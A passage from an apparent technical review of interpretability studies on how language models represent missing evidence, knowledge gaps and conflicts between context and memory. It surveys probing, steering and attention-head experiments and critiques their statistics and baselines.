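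Neither article gives the age, so the evidence is missing in both cases and only the model's knowledge differs. A probe for a general "can I answer" variable should therefore separate the two cases, while a probe for missing evidence alone should not. The SQuAD probe was 85–90% accurate on new SQuAD questions but did badly on the actors, which is evidence against a single general variable.

Heindrich and colleagues also searched for single sparse-autoencoder features that detect unanswerable SQuAD questions. A few of these did fairly well on the actors, which suggests some overlap between missing evidence and missing knowledge. Other features, in an earlier layer, separated the actors with over 80% accuracy, but the SQuAD search had not found them. These results fit a signal that is partly shared and partly specific to each cause better than they fit either of the simpler hypotheses.

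The evidence is still weak because the probe's performance on new datasets varied a lot with the random sample used to train it. The researchers also measured accuracy with a threshold chosen on SQuAD, which may not suit the other datasets.

### Transfer across six datasets

Earlier work such as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had found a signal for unanswerable questions within maths alone. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared three reasons for being unable to answer, with two datasets for each:

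- A maths problem omits something needed to solve it (SUM and UMWP).
- A passage omits the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue).
- No one knows the answer (SelfAware and KUQ). The KUQ questions concern the future, unsolved problems, controversies and hypothetical events.

Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them answerable. The researchers trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt in six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and applied each probe unchanged to the other datasets. They didn't test knowledge gaps or prior override.

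| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.94–0.98 (average over the first four datasets) |
| One maths dataset, then the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage dataset, then the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, in either order | 0.66–0.94 at one choice of layer, 0.38–0.94 at another |
| Maths and MuSiQue, in either order | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware, then SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

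Transfer between datasets with the same cause was good in every model. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain it, because three of the four datasets were built to prevent them. SUM pairs each problem with a slightly edited version. MuSiQue uses the same question twice, the second time replacing one needed paragraph with a similar one that lacks the answer. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions to look like answerable ones (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, *Know What You Don't Know*, 2018). Such close matching is unusual. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which makes puzzles unsolvable by deleting a single example, points out that other benchmarks construct unanswerable questions independently of answerable ones.

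Transfer between maths and passages is harder to interpret. Kamiński and colleagues read all datasets at one layer per model, where probes did best on their own data. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed this layer in three of the six models, and some AUROCs then fell below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe usually ranked answerable questions as more unanswerable than the unanswerable ones. None of the three hypotheses predicts such a reversal. The probe may have relied on a property that accompanies missing information in one dataset and complete information in the other.

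Before the first transfer run, the researchers set a rule for deciding whether transfer between datasets was poor enough to suggest separate representations. Four of the six models met it, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose each layer using only the training dataset. But the rule averages over all pairs of the first four datasets, so it can't show which causes are represented separately.

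### Do questions that no one can answer have their own signal?

Probes trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995 on that dataset but were at or near chance on SUM. This gap may not reflect a separate signal, because the probes could be distinguishing trivia from philosophy. SelfAware and KUQ both take their answerable questions from existing trivia collections and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere. A classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.94 on each of these two datasets, and 0.89–0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other.

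Such a confound can produce even a perfect score. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the whole result.

Kamiński and colleagues made three checks. The apparent separation weakened in each.

Removing the part of the activations that could be predicted from the question's wording still left probes with an AUROC of 0.81–0.92 on SelfAware, so the signal did not come from wording alone. Transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose to 0.77–0.80 in three models, so their poor transfer had evidently come from wording. It stayed at 0.53–0.63 in the other models.

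The researchers compared directions obtained by subtracting average activations. In all six models, the direction for questions that no one can answer was 5–16° further from the maths and passage directions than those were from each other. When the researchers whitened the activations (rescaled them so that they vary equally in every direction), the difference shrank to between −2.4° and +1.4°, and in three models it was reliably negative.

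KUQ probes transferred poorly to SUM in five of the six models at one choice of layer, but they passed the researchers' threshold of 0.65 in three models at another.

Whitening can change the result because a raw angle gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whatever they represent. Variation also matters for detecting false answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the signal in three models was mostly a shift in the average activation, but accounting for how activations vary around that average still closed about 73% of the gap between a detector using one direction and a full classifier. Neither the raw nor the whitened angle is the "true" one, so a separation that appears only in raw coordinates is weak evidence for separate variables. Kamiński and colleagues leave the question open.

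### Conversations that become answerable

A general "can I answer" variable should also change during a conversation, once the user has given enough information. To test this, Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one example, a baker makes six trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. The amount she raises can't be calculated until the user has given all of these facts.

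Probes trained on the single questions failed on the conversations. In the middle and later layers, where they had worked best on single questions, their AUROC was 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested. The best layers for conversations, usually the first one or two, reached 0.77–0.85, partly because of surface features of the text. The probes also classed 74–98% of conversations as answerable before they were, typically by one or two turns.

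Probes trained on the conversations themselves had an AUROC of 0.925–0.935, but a classifier using only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91. Because later turns are more often answerable, the researchers also compared conversations at the same turn, where the probes scored 0.79–0.81 and the word classifier scored 0.79. The activations contain the information, but these results don't show that the probes captured more than the words did.

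The researchers also used the probes as a gate. When the gate indicated that information was missing, the model abstained on single questions and asked for clarification in conversations. The table shows the percentage of single questions that the model correctly answered or correctly abstained on, and the percentage of conversational tasks that it completed correctly.

| Condition | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
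|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions, no gate | 37.8 | 37.8 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| Single questions, probe gate | 58.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 51.5 |
| Single questions, told to abstain if unsure | 63.6 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Conversations, no gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Conversations, probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Conversations, gate using the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
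| Conversations, recap of the user's messages | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

On single questions, the gate clearly improved on no gate, but a one-line instruction did better in all four models. The researchers had trained each gate on the other kinds of question, and its threshold didn't carry over. In the two models they examined, the gate fired on 94–99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions, although it usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance.

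In conversations, information was missing on 74–88% of the turns where the gate fired, compared with 54–58% for a gate that fired at random. Yet the gate reliably improved results in only two of the four models and made Qwen worse. Even a gate that fired exactly when information was missing would have gained at most eight percentage points over the probe.

The muffin example shows why early answers did little damage. The gate made the model ask two useful questions but then failed to detect that the donation was still unknown, so the model answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected its answer to $108. According to Kamiński and colleagues, the main limit is how models use the clarifications they receive rather than how well the gate detects missing information.

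### Steering with three abstention directions

Kamiński and colleagues didn't steer the models, so their results can't show whether any of these signals affects abstention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered models for ambiguous questions, questions about invented entities, and harmful requests. They built pairs of prompts from shared templates. For example, deleting "2006" from "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" makes the question ambiguous, and replacing *Pride and Prejudice* with *Starlight Reverie* makes a question about a novel unanswerable.

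For each cause, the researchers computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations over 64 pairs. They scaled it to length 16 and added or subtracted it at one layer at a time. They did this mainly in Qwen3 4B and tested it on 128 other pairs per cause. In the middle layers, adding a direction could increase abstention on ambiguous questions and invented entities, and subtracting it could reduce abstention for all three causes. Adding a direction also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. Directions from unmatched prompts had weaker effects.

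Steering for one cause of abstention often changed abstention for the others. The invented-entity and harm directions each affected both other causes. The ambiguity direction affected abstention on invented entities but not on harmful requests. In one example, the model at first expressed doubt that a film included an invented character, Susie Trenton. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, it named an invented actress in the role.

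These cross-effects rule out fully separate control of abstention, but they could come from a common decision to decline rather than a shared representation of the causes. Itai and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which different kinds of refusal had geometrically distinct directions, but steering along any of them affected refusals similarly.

The researchers also compared the most effective directions:

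| Pair of causes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question and invented entity | 0.163 | 80.6° |
| Invented entity and harmful request | 0.190 | 79.0° |
| Ambiguous question and harmful request | 0.092 | 84.7° |

A cosine of 0.163 corresponds to an angle of 80.6°, so the two directions are nearly at right angles, and only 2.7% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Itai and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the directions share a component. In a separate control, they found that random vectors have cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the abstention directions. By that standard, 0.163 is about eight standard deviations from zero.

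However, random vectors are a misleading baseline for these cosines. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction in the model's 2,560-dimensional space, whereas activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In an extreme example from *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026), the final activations of OpenAI's small GPT-2 model lie in a narrow cone, and their cosines with the nearest cluster centres are typically above 0.98.

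Subtracting one average from another removes what all activations have in common, but the difference still lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary. Two unrelated edits to a prompt can therefore produce directions that overlap. If activations varied equally in 40 dimensions and hardly at all in the rest, the cosines between unrelated differences would have a standard deviation of 1/√40, or about 0.16, and a cosine of 0.163 would be unremarkable. A better baseline would use edits that shouldn't affect abstention, such as replacing one famous novel with another.

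The steering control has a similar weakness. Random vectors had no clear effect on abstention, but they point mostly in directions along which activations hardly vary. The cosine similarities are also between directions from different layers (layer 20 for ambiguity, 19 for invented entities and 17 for harm), so they could be lower or higher than they would be within one layer.

The cosines can't explain why some cross-effects worked only one way, because cosine similarity is symmetric. The strength of the original refusals may help explain the asymmetry. Qwen3 refused all the harmful requests before any steering, so a weak push from the ambiguity direction may not have been enough to change its response.

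### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much closer agreement between two of these causes. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in a similar form. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it refers to something fictional or unsupported, and another because it is unsafe or invades someone's privacy. The other two are matched versions that the model should answer. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and versions of those models with extra refusal training.

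At the layer of closest agreement, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions was 0.70–0.79, an angle of about 37–46°. Itai and colleagues measured 79° for a similar comparison, so the result evidently depends heavily on the choice of prompts and layers. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Their directions therefore always include the difference between refusing and answering. Many of their prompts also ask for things like a person's phone number, which a model might refuse to give for privacy reasons even when the person is fictional.

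They then split each direction into a shared part and a specific part. With each direction scaled to length one, the shared part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the specific part 0.32–0.39. These lengths give no information beyond the cosine *c*, because the shared part always has length √((1 + *c*)/2) in this method. Two directions at right angles would still each have a "shared" part of length 0.71.

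Probes trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 81–86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. Another possible reason is that knowledge refusals were easier to detect even when probes were trained and tested on the same kind of refusal, with 95–96% accuracy compared with 82–86% for safety refusals. In the geometry above, any partly aligned probe detects causes with larger shifts more easily, which would produce some asymmetry even if both kinds of refusal had the same shared part.

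The two kinds of refusal differed much more clearly in the last layers. There, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words about what is currently known from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction usually increased refusals, though much less in Gemma than in Llama. In the researchers' example, adding only the specific part changed the model's stated reason for refusing. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. But the late differences may reflect how models phrase refusals rather than how they detect the reasons for them.

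### A signal in length instead of direction

Korun's main experiment compared three kinds of failure in GPT-2, using 15 prompts for each: nearly empty prompts such as "It is", ambiguous ones such as "She picked up the bat and", and strings of technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen together. Korun calls the last kind a coverage gap, which is the closest of the three to a knowledge gap.

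Only the coverage gaps stood out, and their vectors differed in length but not in direction. In the final layer, their vectors' average length was 237, compared with 244–246 for the other two kinds. It was the lowest in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from either of the other kinds was statistically significant in at most four runs. Korun notes that the rare words in these prompts may explain the difference. Treating each generated word as an independent observation would have made the evidence look stronger by producing significant results 4–16 times as often.

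The result is weak evidence about current models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has only 124 million parameters. But it does point to a gap in the other studies, because the vectors for two causes could have the same direction but different lengths, and a comparison of angles would miss that difference.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies includes prior override. *PRISM* (2026) compares it with a lack of knowledge, but only through maps of the model's attention. When the model followed its prior over the evidence, its attention was spread over general words rather than focused on the evidence. When the model lacked the knowledge and the passage was misleading, its attention concentrated on the misleading words. These maps come from different prompts, and the comparison doesn't use probes or interventions, so it can't show whether the two causes have separate representations.

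No study seems to have compared missing evidence, knowledge gaps and prior override using matched questions in the same model. Such a study could ask the border question about some countries whose neighbours the model knows and some whose neighbours it doesn't. It could ask each question once with a passage that gives the answer and once with a passage that doesn't, and let the model answer from memory. A general "can I answer" variable should be low only when the passage lacks the answer and the model doesn't know it. A separate variable for missing evidence should depend on whether the passage gives the answer, even when the model already knows it.

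The Brazil passage would add a case of prior override, where the model ignores its evidence. There the model has both a passage that supports an answer and an answer of its own, so a general "can I answer" variable should be high. A detector based on that variable could work well for missing evidence and missing knowledge but still miss prior override.

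## Interventions on text models when the passage and memory disagree

Researchers study how prior overrides happen by giving a model a false statement about something it knows. They then change parts of the model as it runs and see whether the answer moves towards the statement or towards memory.

### The altered-capital experiment

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, designed the test that most later work copies. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model that replies "Warsaw" has answered from memory, and one that replies "London" has followed the prompt. Pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals gave almost 63,000 such prompts. Pythia 1.4B followed the prompt 26% of the time and gave the remembered capital 43% of the time. It answered from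 memory more often when the country was common in its training text. The prompt contains no instruction about which source to use, so "Warsaw" is an override only in the sense that the model's memory determined the answer.

The prompt creates a conflict only if the model knows the capital. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment in 31 models, added five other kinds of fact, and also asked for each fact without a false statement in the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any of the books. When these models repeated a false author from the prompt, it filled a gap in their knowledge rather than overriding a memory. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so in those cases the prompt did conflict with memory.

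### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that favour one answer over the other. Each head adds a vector **o** to the residual stream at the last position. The model then scores every possible next token by multiplying the stream with a fixed vector **w** for that token. A head's direct push towards "London" and away from "Warsaw" is therefore

push = (**w**(London) − **w**(Warsaw)) · **o**

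The experiment used two of the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B: a *memory head*, which favoured the remembered city, and a *context head*, which favoured the city in the prompt. Each intervention multiplied a head's output by a number α as the model ran. An α of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and an α of 0 ablates the head. Setting α to −0.7 for the memory head raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced memory answers to 4%. Memory answers were much harder to increase. Strengthening the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%.

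A negative α reverses the head's contribution, so it lowers the model's score for "Warsaw". The experiment shows that changing one head is enough to change the answer, but not that this head normally determines which source the model uses. The head also seems to specialise in geography rather than memory in general. The tokens it promotes most are largely place names, and on a dataset of more varied facts the same setting reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones.

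Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for groups of such heads. They first blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt in GPT-2 XL. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false city made the remembered answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore contained both a city to copy and a country name that helped the model recall the correct city.

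To score individual heads, Jin and colleagues replaced the false city with a placeholder and recorded every head's output. They then reran the original prompt, giving one head its output from the placeholder run and holding the others at their original values. The change in the two answers' probabilities measures that head's importance, excluding effects that pass through changes in other heads. Setting the outputs of selected heads to zero raised the average share of memory answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing a different set raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. They suggest that the two groups "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity". If so, an override would show up inside the model simply as memory heads outweighing context heads.

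In one of their experiments, they gave GPT-2 XL a true statement of a country's capital followed by a false one, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. The true statement agreed with the model's memory, but blocking attention showed that the model was now copying the capital from the statement rather than recalling it from the country's name. Withholding the true statement could not have shown this, because the model could have recalled the capital anyway. The true statement came first in the prompt, which may partly explain why the model chose it.

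### Heads that change roles

The two groups of heads are less stable than this account suggests. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared one false sentence with a fluent paragraph supporting the same false answer. The table shows how removing each of four heads from Google's Gemma 2B changed the probabilities of the two answers.

| Head removed | One sentence: prompt's answer | One sentence: remembered answer | Paragraph: prompt's answer | Paragraph: remembered answer |
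|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the passage is one sentence long, all four heads act as memory heads in Jin and colleagues' sense, because removing them makes the answer in the prompt more likely. Li and colleagues call them context heads, which reverses the earlier usage. When the passage is a paragraph, removing the last two heads has the opposite effect.

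The same pattern appeared when they removed whole layers, MLPs or attention modules. Nearly every removal lowered the probability of the remembered answer when there was no false statement and raised it when there was a false paragraph. Some of this is expected, because a model that is almost certain of the paragraph's answer can hardly become more certain, so most damage will shift probability elsewhere. That doesn't explain the table as well, since removing the first two heads still made the paragraph's answer more probable.

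The effects of removing individual heads were also not additive. Li and colleagues ranked attention heads for which removing each one alone made the remembered answer more likely when the prompt contained a false paragraph. That answer's probability was 0.03 in the unchanged model. Removing the top-ranked head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

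They use a small artificial transformer to show how this can happen. It has two layers with one head each, and it can do two tasks: recall a fact about a subject, and copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a cue. The second head handles both. When a prompt offers both a subject and a token to copy, the model copies if

exp(C₁) · C₃ > exp(C₂) · C₄

and recalls the fact if the inequality is reversed. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the token to copy and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the corresponding answers. To find the token to copy, the second head relies on information written by the first. If a researcher removes the first head, the second stops copying and starts recalling. Both heads had looked like context heads when tested one at a time, but removing both destroys the recall as well. This proves that one head can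 hold both roles and that removals can work against each other, though heads in large models need not be built this way.

Li and colleagues run the model twice so that changing an early head doesn't alter the correction applied to a later one. They record the chosen heads' outputs in an unmodified first run and add scaled copies of them in the second. With this method, Gemma 2B given false paragraphs gave the correct remembered answer 73.4% of the time on average across six kinds of fact, compared with 0.2% without intervention and 42.4% with Jin and colleagues' pruning.

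Gains were smaller in the other direction, toward the passage's answer, which matters more for grounded answers. On one set of passages with altered names, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 18.5% of the time before the intervention and 35.3% after it. The scoring required an exact match, which probably makes both figures too low.

### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues (September 2026) agree that head roles do not generalise well, and add that the balance between memory and prompt is not a stable property of a model. They tested Qwen3 14B with two wordings after the same false statement. The model never gave the remembered capital when the question took the form Yu and colleagues used, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

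Other small changes also had large effects. When the false statement was repeated once, every Pythia model followed it in 85–97% of cases. Inserting about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the statement and the question raised this rate from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by up to 39 percentage points in other model families. Only a coherent passage supporting the false answer had a consistent effect, making all 31 models follow that answer more often.

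This makes it harder to find the components that cause overrides. A researcher testing Qwen3 14B would find no overrides with the first wording and almost only overrides with the second. Heads that separate overrides from other answers across such prompts may be responding to the wording.

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores, rather than intervening on heads. They found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows when the preference becomes readable, but earlier layers may already have determined the choice. They also gave instruction-tuned models plain text instead of the chat format they normally receive, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

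### A single direction that selects the source

If the role of a head depends on what earlier layers have computed, an earlier signal might tell later layers which source to use. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for one in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They fine-tuned the model on prompts that contain a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. The model gets credit for a pair of prompts only if it answers correctly under both instructions.
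2. They copied attention outputs at the last token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying layers 12–16 was enough to switch the answer. The passage's answer became probable only after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers carry the choice of source rather than the answer.
3. At layer 16, they trained a unit vector **u** so that swapping only the component along **u** would switch the answer. If **h** is the activation in one run and **h**′ the activation in the other, the new activation is **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** + (**u** · **h**′)**u**.
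4. They deleted the instruction and set the component along **u** to a fixed value, +6 to select the passage or −6 to select memory.

With the component set in this way, the fine-tuned model answered 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 95% when given the instructions. Using the same direction, the ordinary instruction-tuned model answered 73% correctly, well above its score when it was only told which source to use. Minder and colleagues found directions that work similarly in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

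This is strong evidence that one direction can control the choice between two available answers. But Minder and colleagues trained **u** only on pairs that the model had answered correctly under both instructions, so in every example the passage supplied one answer and memory supplied another. None of the examples involved missing evidence, a knowledge gap or a passage that agreed with memory.

The two values of the component along **u** also come from explicit instructions. When a model overrides a passage without being told to, this component may or may not move towards −6. Forcing it to −6 shows only that the model then answers from memory.

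### What a single axis cannot measure

Suppose that an activation holds an amount *c* of support from the context and an amount *p* from parametric (stored) knowledge, along two directions of length one at right angles to each other:

**h** = *c* **u**꜀ + *p* **u**ₚ + everything else

An axis that points towards the context and away from memory gives the reading *c* − *p*, up to a constant factor. The table shows this reading for the border question, using made-up amounts, alongside the reading *c* + *p* from a different axis.

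| Case | *c* | *p* | *c* − *p* | *c* + *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage names Ukraine; model doesn't know the answer | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Passage is empty; model remembers Ukraine | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Passage and memory both supply Ukraine | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Passage is empty and model doesn't know; it invents an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage names Brazil; model answers Ukraine | 3 | 5 | −2 | 8 |
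| Passage is empty; model faintly remembers Ukraine | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The reading *c* − *p* is zero when both sources strongly support the answer and also when neither does. A detector based on it would treat an invented answer like the best-supported answer in the table. It would also give the prior override the same score as a weak memory with no evidence, although the prior override calls for rereading the passage and the weak memory calls for finding one. The reading *c* + *p* separates these cases but can't distinguish between an answer based only on the passage and one recalled without a passage.

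Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, prove that every single axis has this problem. Whatever its angle, an axis gives a reading *r* = *ac* + *bp* for some fixed numbers *a* and *b*. If *b* is not zero, choose any number δ, add δ to *c* and subtract *a*δ/*b* from *p*. The new reading is

*a*(*c* + δ) + *b*(*p* − *a*δ/*b*) = *ac* + *a*δ + *bp* − *a*δ = *ac* + *bp*

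so infinitely many pairs of amounts give the same reading. With *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and δ = −3, the override (3, 5) becomes the weak memory (0, 2). If *b* is zero, the axis doesn't measure *p* at all. No choice of threshold can help, since the cases have identical readings.

The proof assumes that the model represents two separate amounts, but whether it does is the question. If the model computed only the difference between them, a single axis would capture that difference completely. The proof also applies only to measuring the amounts, not to controlling which source the model uses. Minder and colleagues' direction can switch the model from one source to the other without showing how much support each provides.

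### The rank-2 experiments

Islam and colleagues replace the single direction, which spans a rank-1 subspace, with two perpendicular directions spanning a *rank-2 subspace*, one for the context and one for memory. They use three versions of each prompt, with instructions to ignore the context, consider only the context, or consider the context. They train the memory direction so that copying the activation's component along it from the "ignore" run into the "consider" run makes the model give the answer from memory. They train the context direction the same way, using the "only" run and the answer from the context.

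The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. In some questions, the context and the model's memory agree, conflict or each supply part of the answer. In others, the context is irrelevant and the model answers from memory. On a single axis, the readings for these groups overlapped and averaged close to zero. With separate directions for context and memory, the context component tended to be larger on datasets made up mostly of conflicts, and the memory component tended to be larger on datasets where the two sources mostly agreed.

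As further evidence for two directions, they report that the top two dimensions explain nearly all the variation in the answers' activations. Their formula exaggerates this share because it squares the size of the variation in each dimension twice instead of once, which gives the largest dimensions too much weight. Suppose the sizes were 4 and 2 in the first two dimensions and 1 in each of ten others. Those two dimensions would explain 67% of the variation by the ordinary measure, but 96% by this formula. Even a high figure on the ordinary measure wouldn't show that the dimensions concern the source of knowledge.

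The interventions give better evidence. Islam and colleagues removed the instruction about which source to use and set the two components directly:

| Intended behaviour | *c* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Favour memory | 1.95 | 2.50 |
| Favour the context | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Use both | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The answers matched those given under the corresponding instruction in 83–96% of cases. When the sources agree, all three instructions should lead to the same answer, so the answers could match even if the intervention had no effect. The 83–93% match on the conflict datasets is therefore more informative. All of the settings also keep both amounts fairly high, so the experiment doesn't test whether low values of both correspond to having neither evidence nor knowledge.

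They also steered answers to questions about documents, summaries and similar tasks. Another language model judged 243 of 450 unsteered responses to contain hallucinations. Setting the memory component to 2.1, close to its average in text without hallucinations, reduced that number to 202. Setting the context component to 1.94 reduced it to 221, and setting both reduced it to 193.

The first and last reductions are unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for the context component alone is weaker. Islam and colleagues report a p-value of 0.048 for it, while a standard comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.14. A test that paired the responses to each prompt might give a different figure. They did not compare these settings with a random direction, so any disturbance of the activations could have produced some of the improvement. They also acknowledge that another method reduced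 hallucinations more, and conclude that the memory direction is not a complete explanation.

### Whether normalised scores lose the second dimension

To follow the two sources through a long answer, Islam and colleagues convert the amounts at each token into shares:

context share = *c* / (*c* + *p*)

memory share = *p* / (*c* + *p*)

The shares always add up to 1, so they again reduce to a single number. This brings back the worst confusion in the table, between an answer with two good sources and an invented one, which the original amounts distinguish. Each share is 0.5 whether *c* and *p* are both 4 or both 0.01, and the shares are undefined when both are exactly zero. The shares do separate the override in the table (0.375 and 0.625) from the weak memory with no passage (0 and 1), so they lose different information than *c* − *p* does.

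Islam and colleagues don't normalise for one-token answers, and they give average amounts for the set of responses about documents:

| Text | Average *c* | Average *p* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hallucinations | 1.86 | 2.23 | 4.08 |
| Without hallucinations | 1.94 | 2.09 | 4.03 |

The sum of the two components is slightly higher for these hallucinations. It should be much lower if they mostly came from having neither evidence nor knowledge, and if the components measured the support from each source. The hallucinations may come mainly from memory, as Islam and colleagues suggest. A component of zero may also not mean zero support, because activations usually have a large average part that is the same for all inputs and can shift every reading up or down. The amounts also ignore sign, so components of −2 and +2 count as the same.

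A direct test would pair questions about invented people with irrelevant passages and check whether both components are lower than when either source is available. Islam and colleagues' categories don't include such questions. Keeping the two components separate makes it possible to look for cases where neither source is available, but nobody has yet shown that the two directions identify them.

### Errors with no remembered answer

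Researchers running a conflict experiment can also mistake a misreading for an override. A model may ignore "Brazil" in the passage even though a probe can recover "Brazil" from its activations. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) shows that this pattern can occur without a remembered answer, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that the prior suppressed the evidence.

Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens, and asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. The pairs are newly drawn for every prompt, so the model can get the answer only from the prompt. It may still favour some action words over others, but it has no stored fact about the answer, so its errors are cases of misread evidence.

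The researchers trained linear probes to recover the correct action from 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Two of the models made too few errors to analyse. In the other 14, the probes recovered the correct action in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probes tended to switch to the action paired with the new noun, so they weren't just detecting which words were present or came last.

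So a model can represent the right answer from its prompt in decodable form and still give a wrong one, even when prior knowledge doesn't explain the error. The correct action may often have been the model's second choice, in which case the model did use the information but ranked another action slightly higher.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then tested whether this information could correct the answer. They averaged the activations for each action and subtracted the average for the model's answer from the average for the probe's answer. They added the resulting direction at the last token. If the probe and the model agreed, the direction was zero, so nothing changed. The test used six pairs and 256 distracting tokens. The table gives percentages for five of the eight models.

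| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Errors repaired: probe's direction | Errors repaired: random direction | Errors repaired: true answer's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 8 | 94 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 6 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 18 | 100 |

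Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The random directions had the same length as the probe's, so the size of the change can't explain the repairs. The intervention also made 3–36% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right.

These results set a higher standard for identifying an override. Even when a model has misread the passage, it can be possible to decode the passage's answer from the run or to correct the output by steering towards that answer, so neither result is enough to show an override. A better test would weaken memory's contribution and leave the passage's contribution alone. In the border question, this should change "Ukraine" to "Brazil" when the passage names Brazil, but it should not correct a model that reads a passage about Ukraine and answers "Hungary".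 If it corrected both errors equally well, it would probably be strengthening attention to the passage in general.

The repairs also have limits. The probes did little better than guessing when a later instruction in the prompt replaced one of the pairs. In a separate replication with a fixed layer and strength, steering repaired 25–59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Even steering along the direction for the true answer repaired only 13–38% of errors in the non-Pythia models, so a better probe would not have been enough. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, one of them on a clinical task, in which steering failed to correct errors that probes could detect. Those studies used other tasks, layers and directions, so it isn't clear which difference caused the failures.

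## What vision-language models represent when the image is missing or unused

An image reaches the language model by a different route from the question. This narrows down where the model could represent that the image is missing or doesn't answer the question.

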